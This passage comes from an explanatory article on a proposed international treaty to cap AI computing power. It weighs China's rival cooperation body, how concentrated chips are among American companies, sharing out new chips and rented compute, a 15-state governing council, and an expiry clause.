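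China could use this resentment. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Xi stressed openness in his speech at the launch, and Chinese companies give away many of their best models. Governments that rely on those models would not welcome an American-backed rule that made future models scarcer.

One reply is that AI is already concentrated. A few American companies own most of the largest clusters, and without a limit they can keep buying more. A cap could reduce these companies' share if the rules reserved some new chips for other countries. If total computing power were allowed to grow by 10% a year, and half of the new chips went to countries other than the United States and China, those countries' share would rise from 10% to about 25% in five years.

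Renting out computing power would also help, since a hospital in Kenya can use it without owning a data centre. O'Keefe's plan would go further and share the profits from AI. But renting leaves a country dependent on whoever owns the chips, and Chinese companies have just seen how quickly the United States can restrict access.

The draft treaty's council of 15 states would give smaller countries more say than a council of two, although each new member makes it harder to agree on changes. The council could publish its decisions and let companies appeal them to independent judges.

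An expiry date would make the limit easier for critics to accept, because the limit would lapse unless members voted to renew it. This would also suit the United States and China, neither of which wants to be bound forever by terms that may turn out badly. But knowing when the limit might end would give each country a reason to prepare for the race that could follow.
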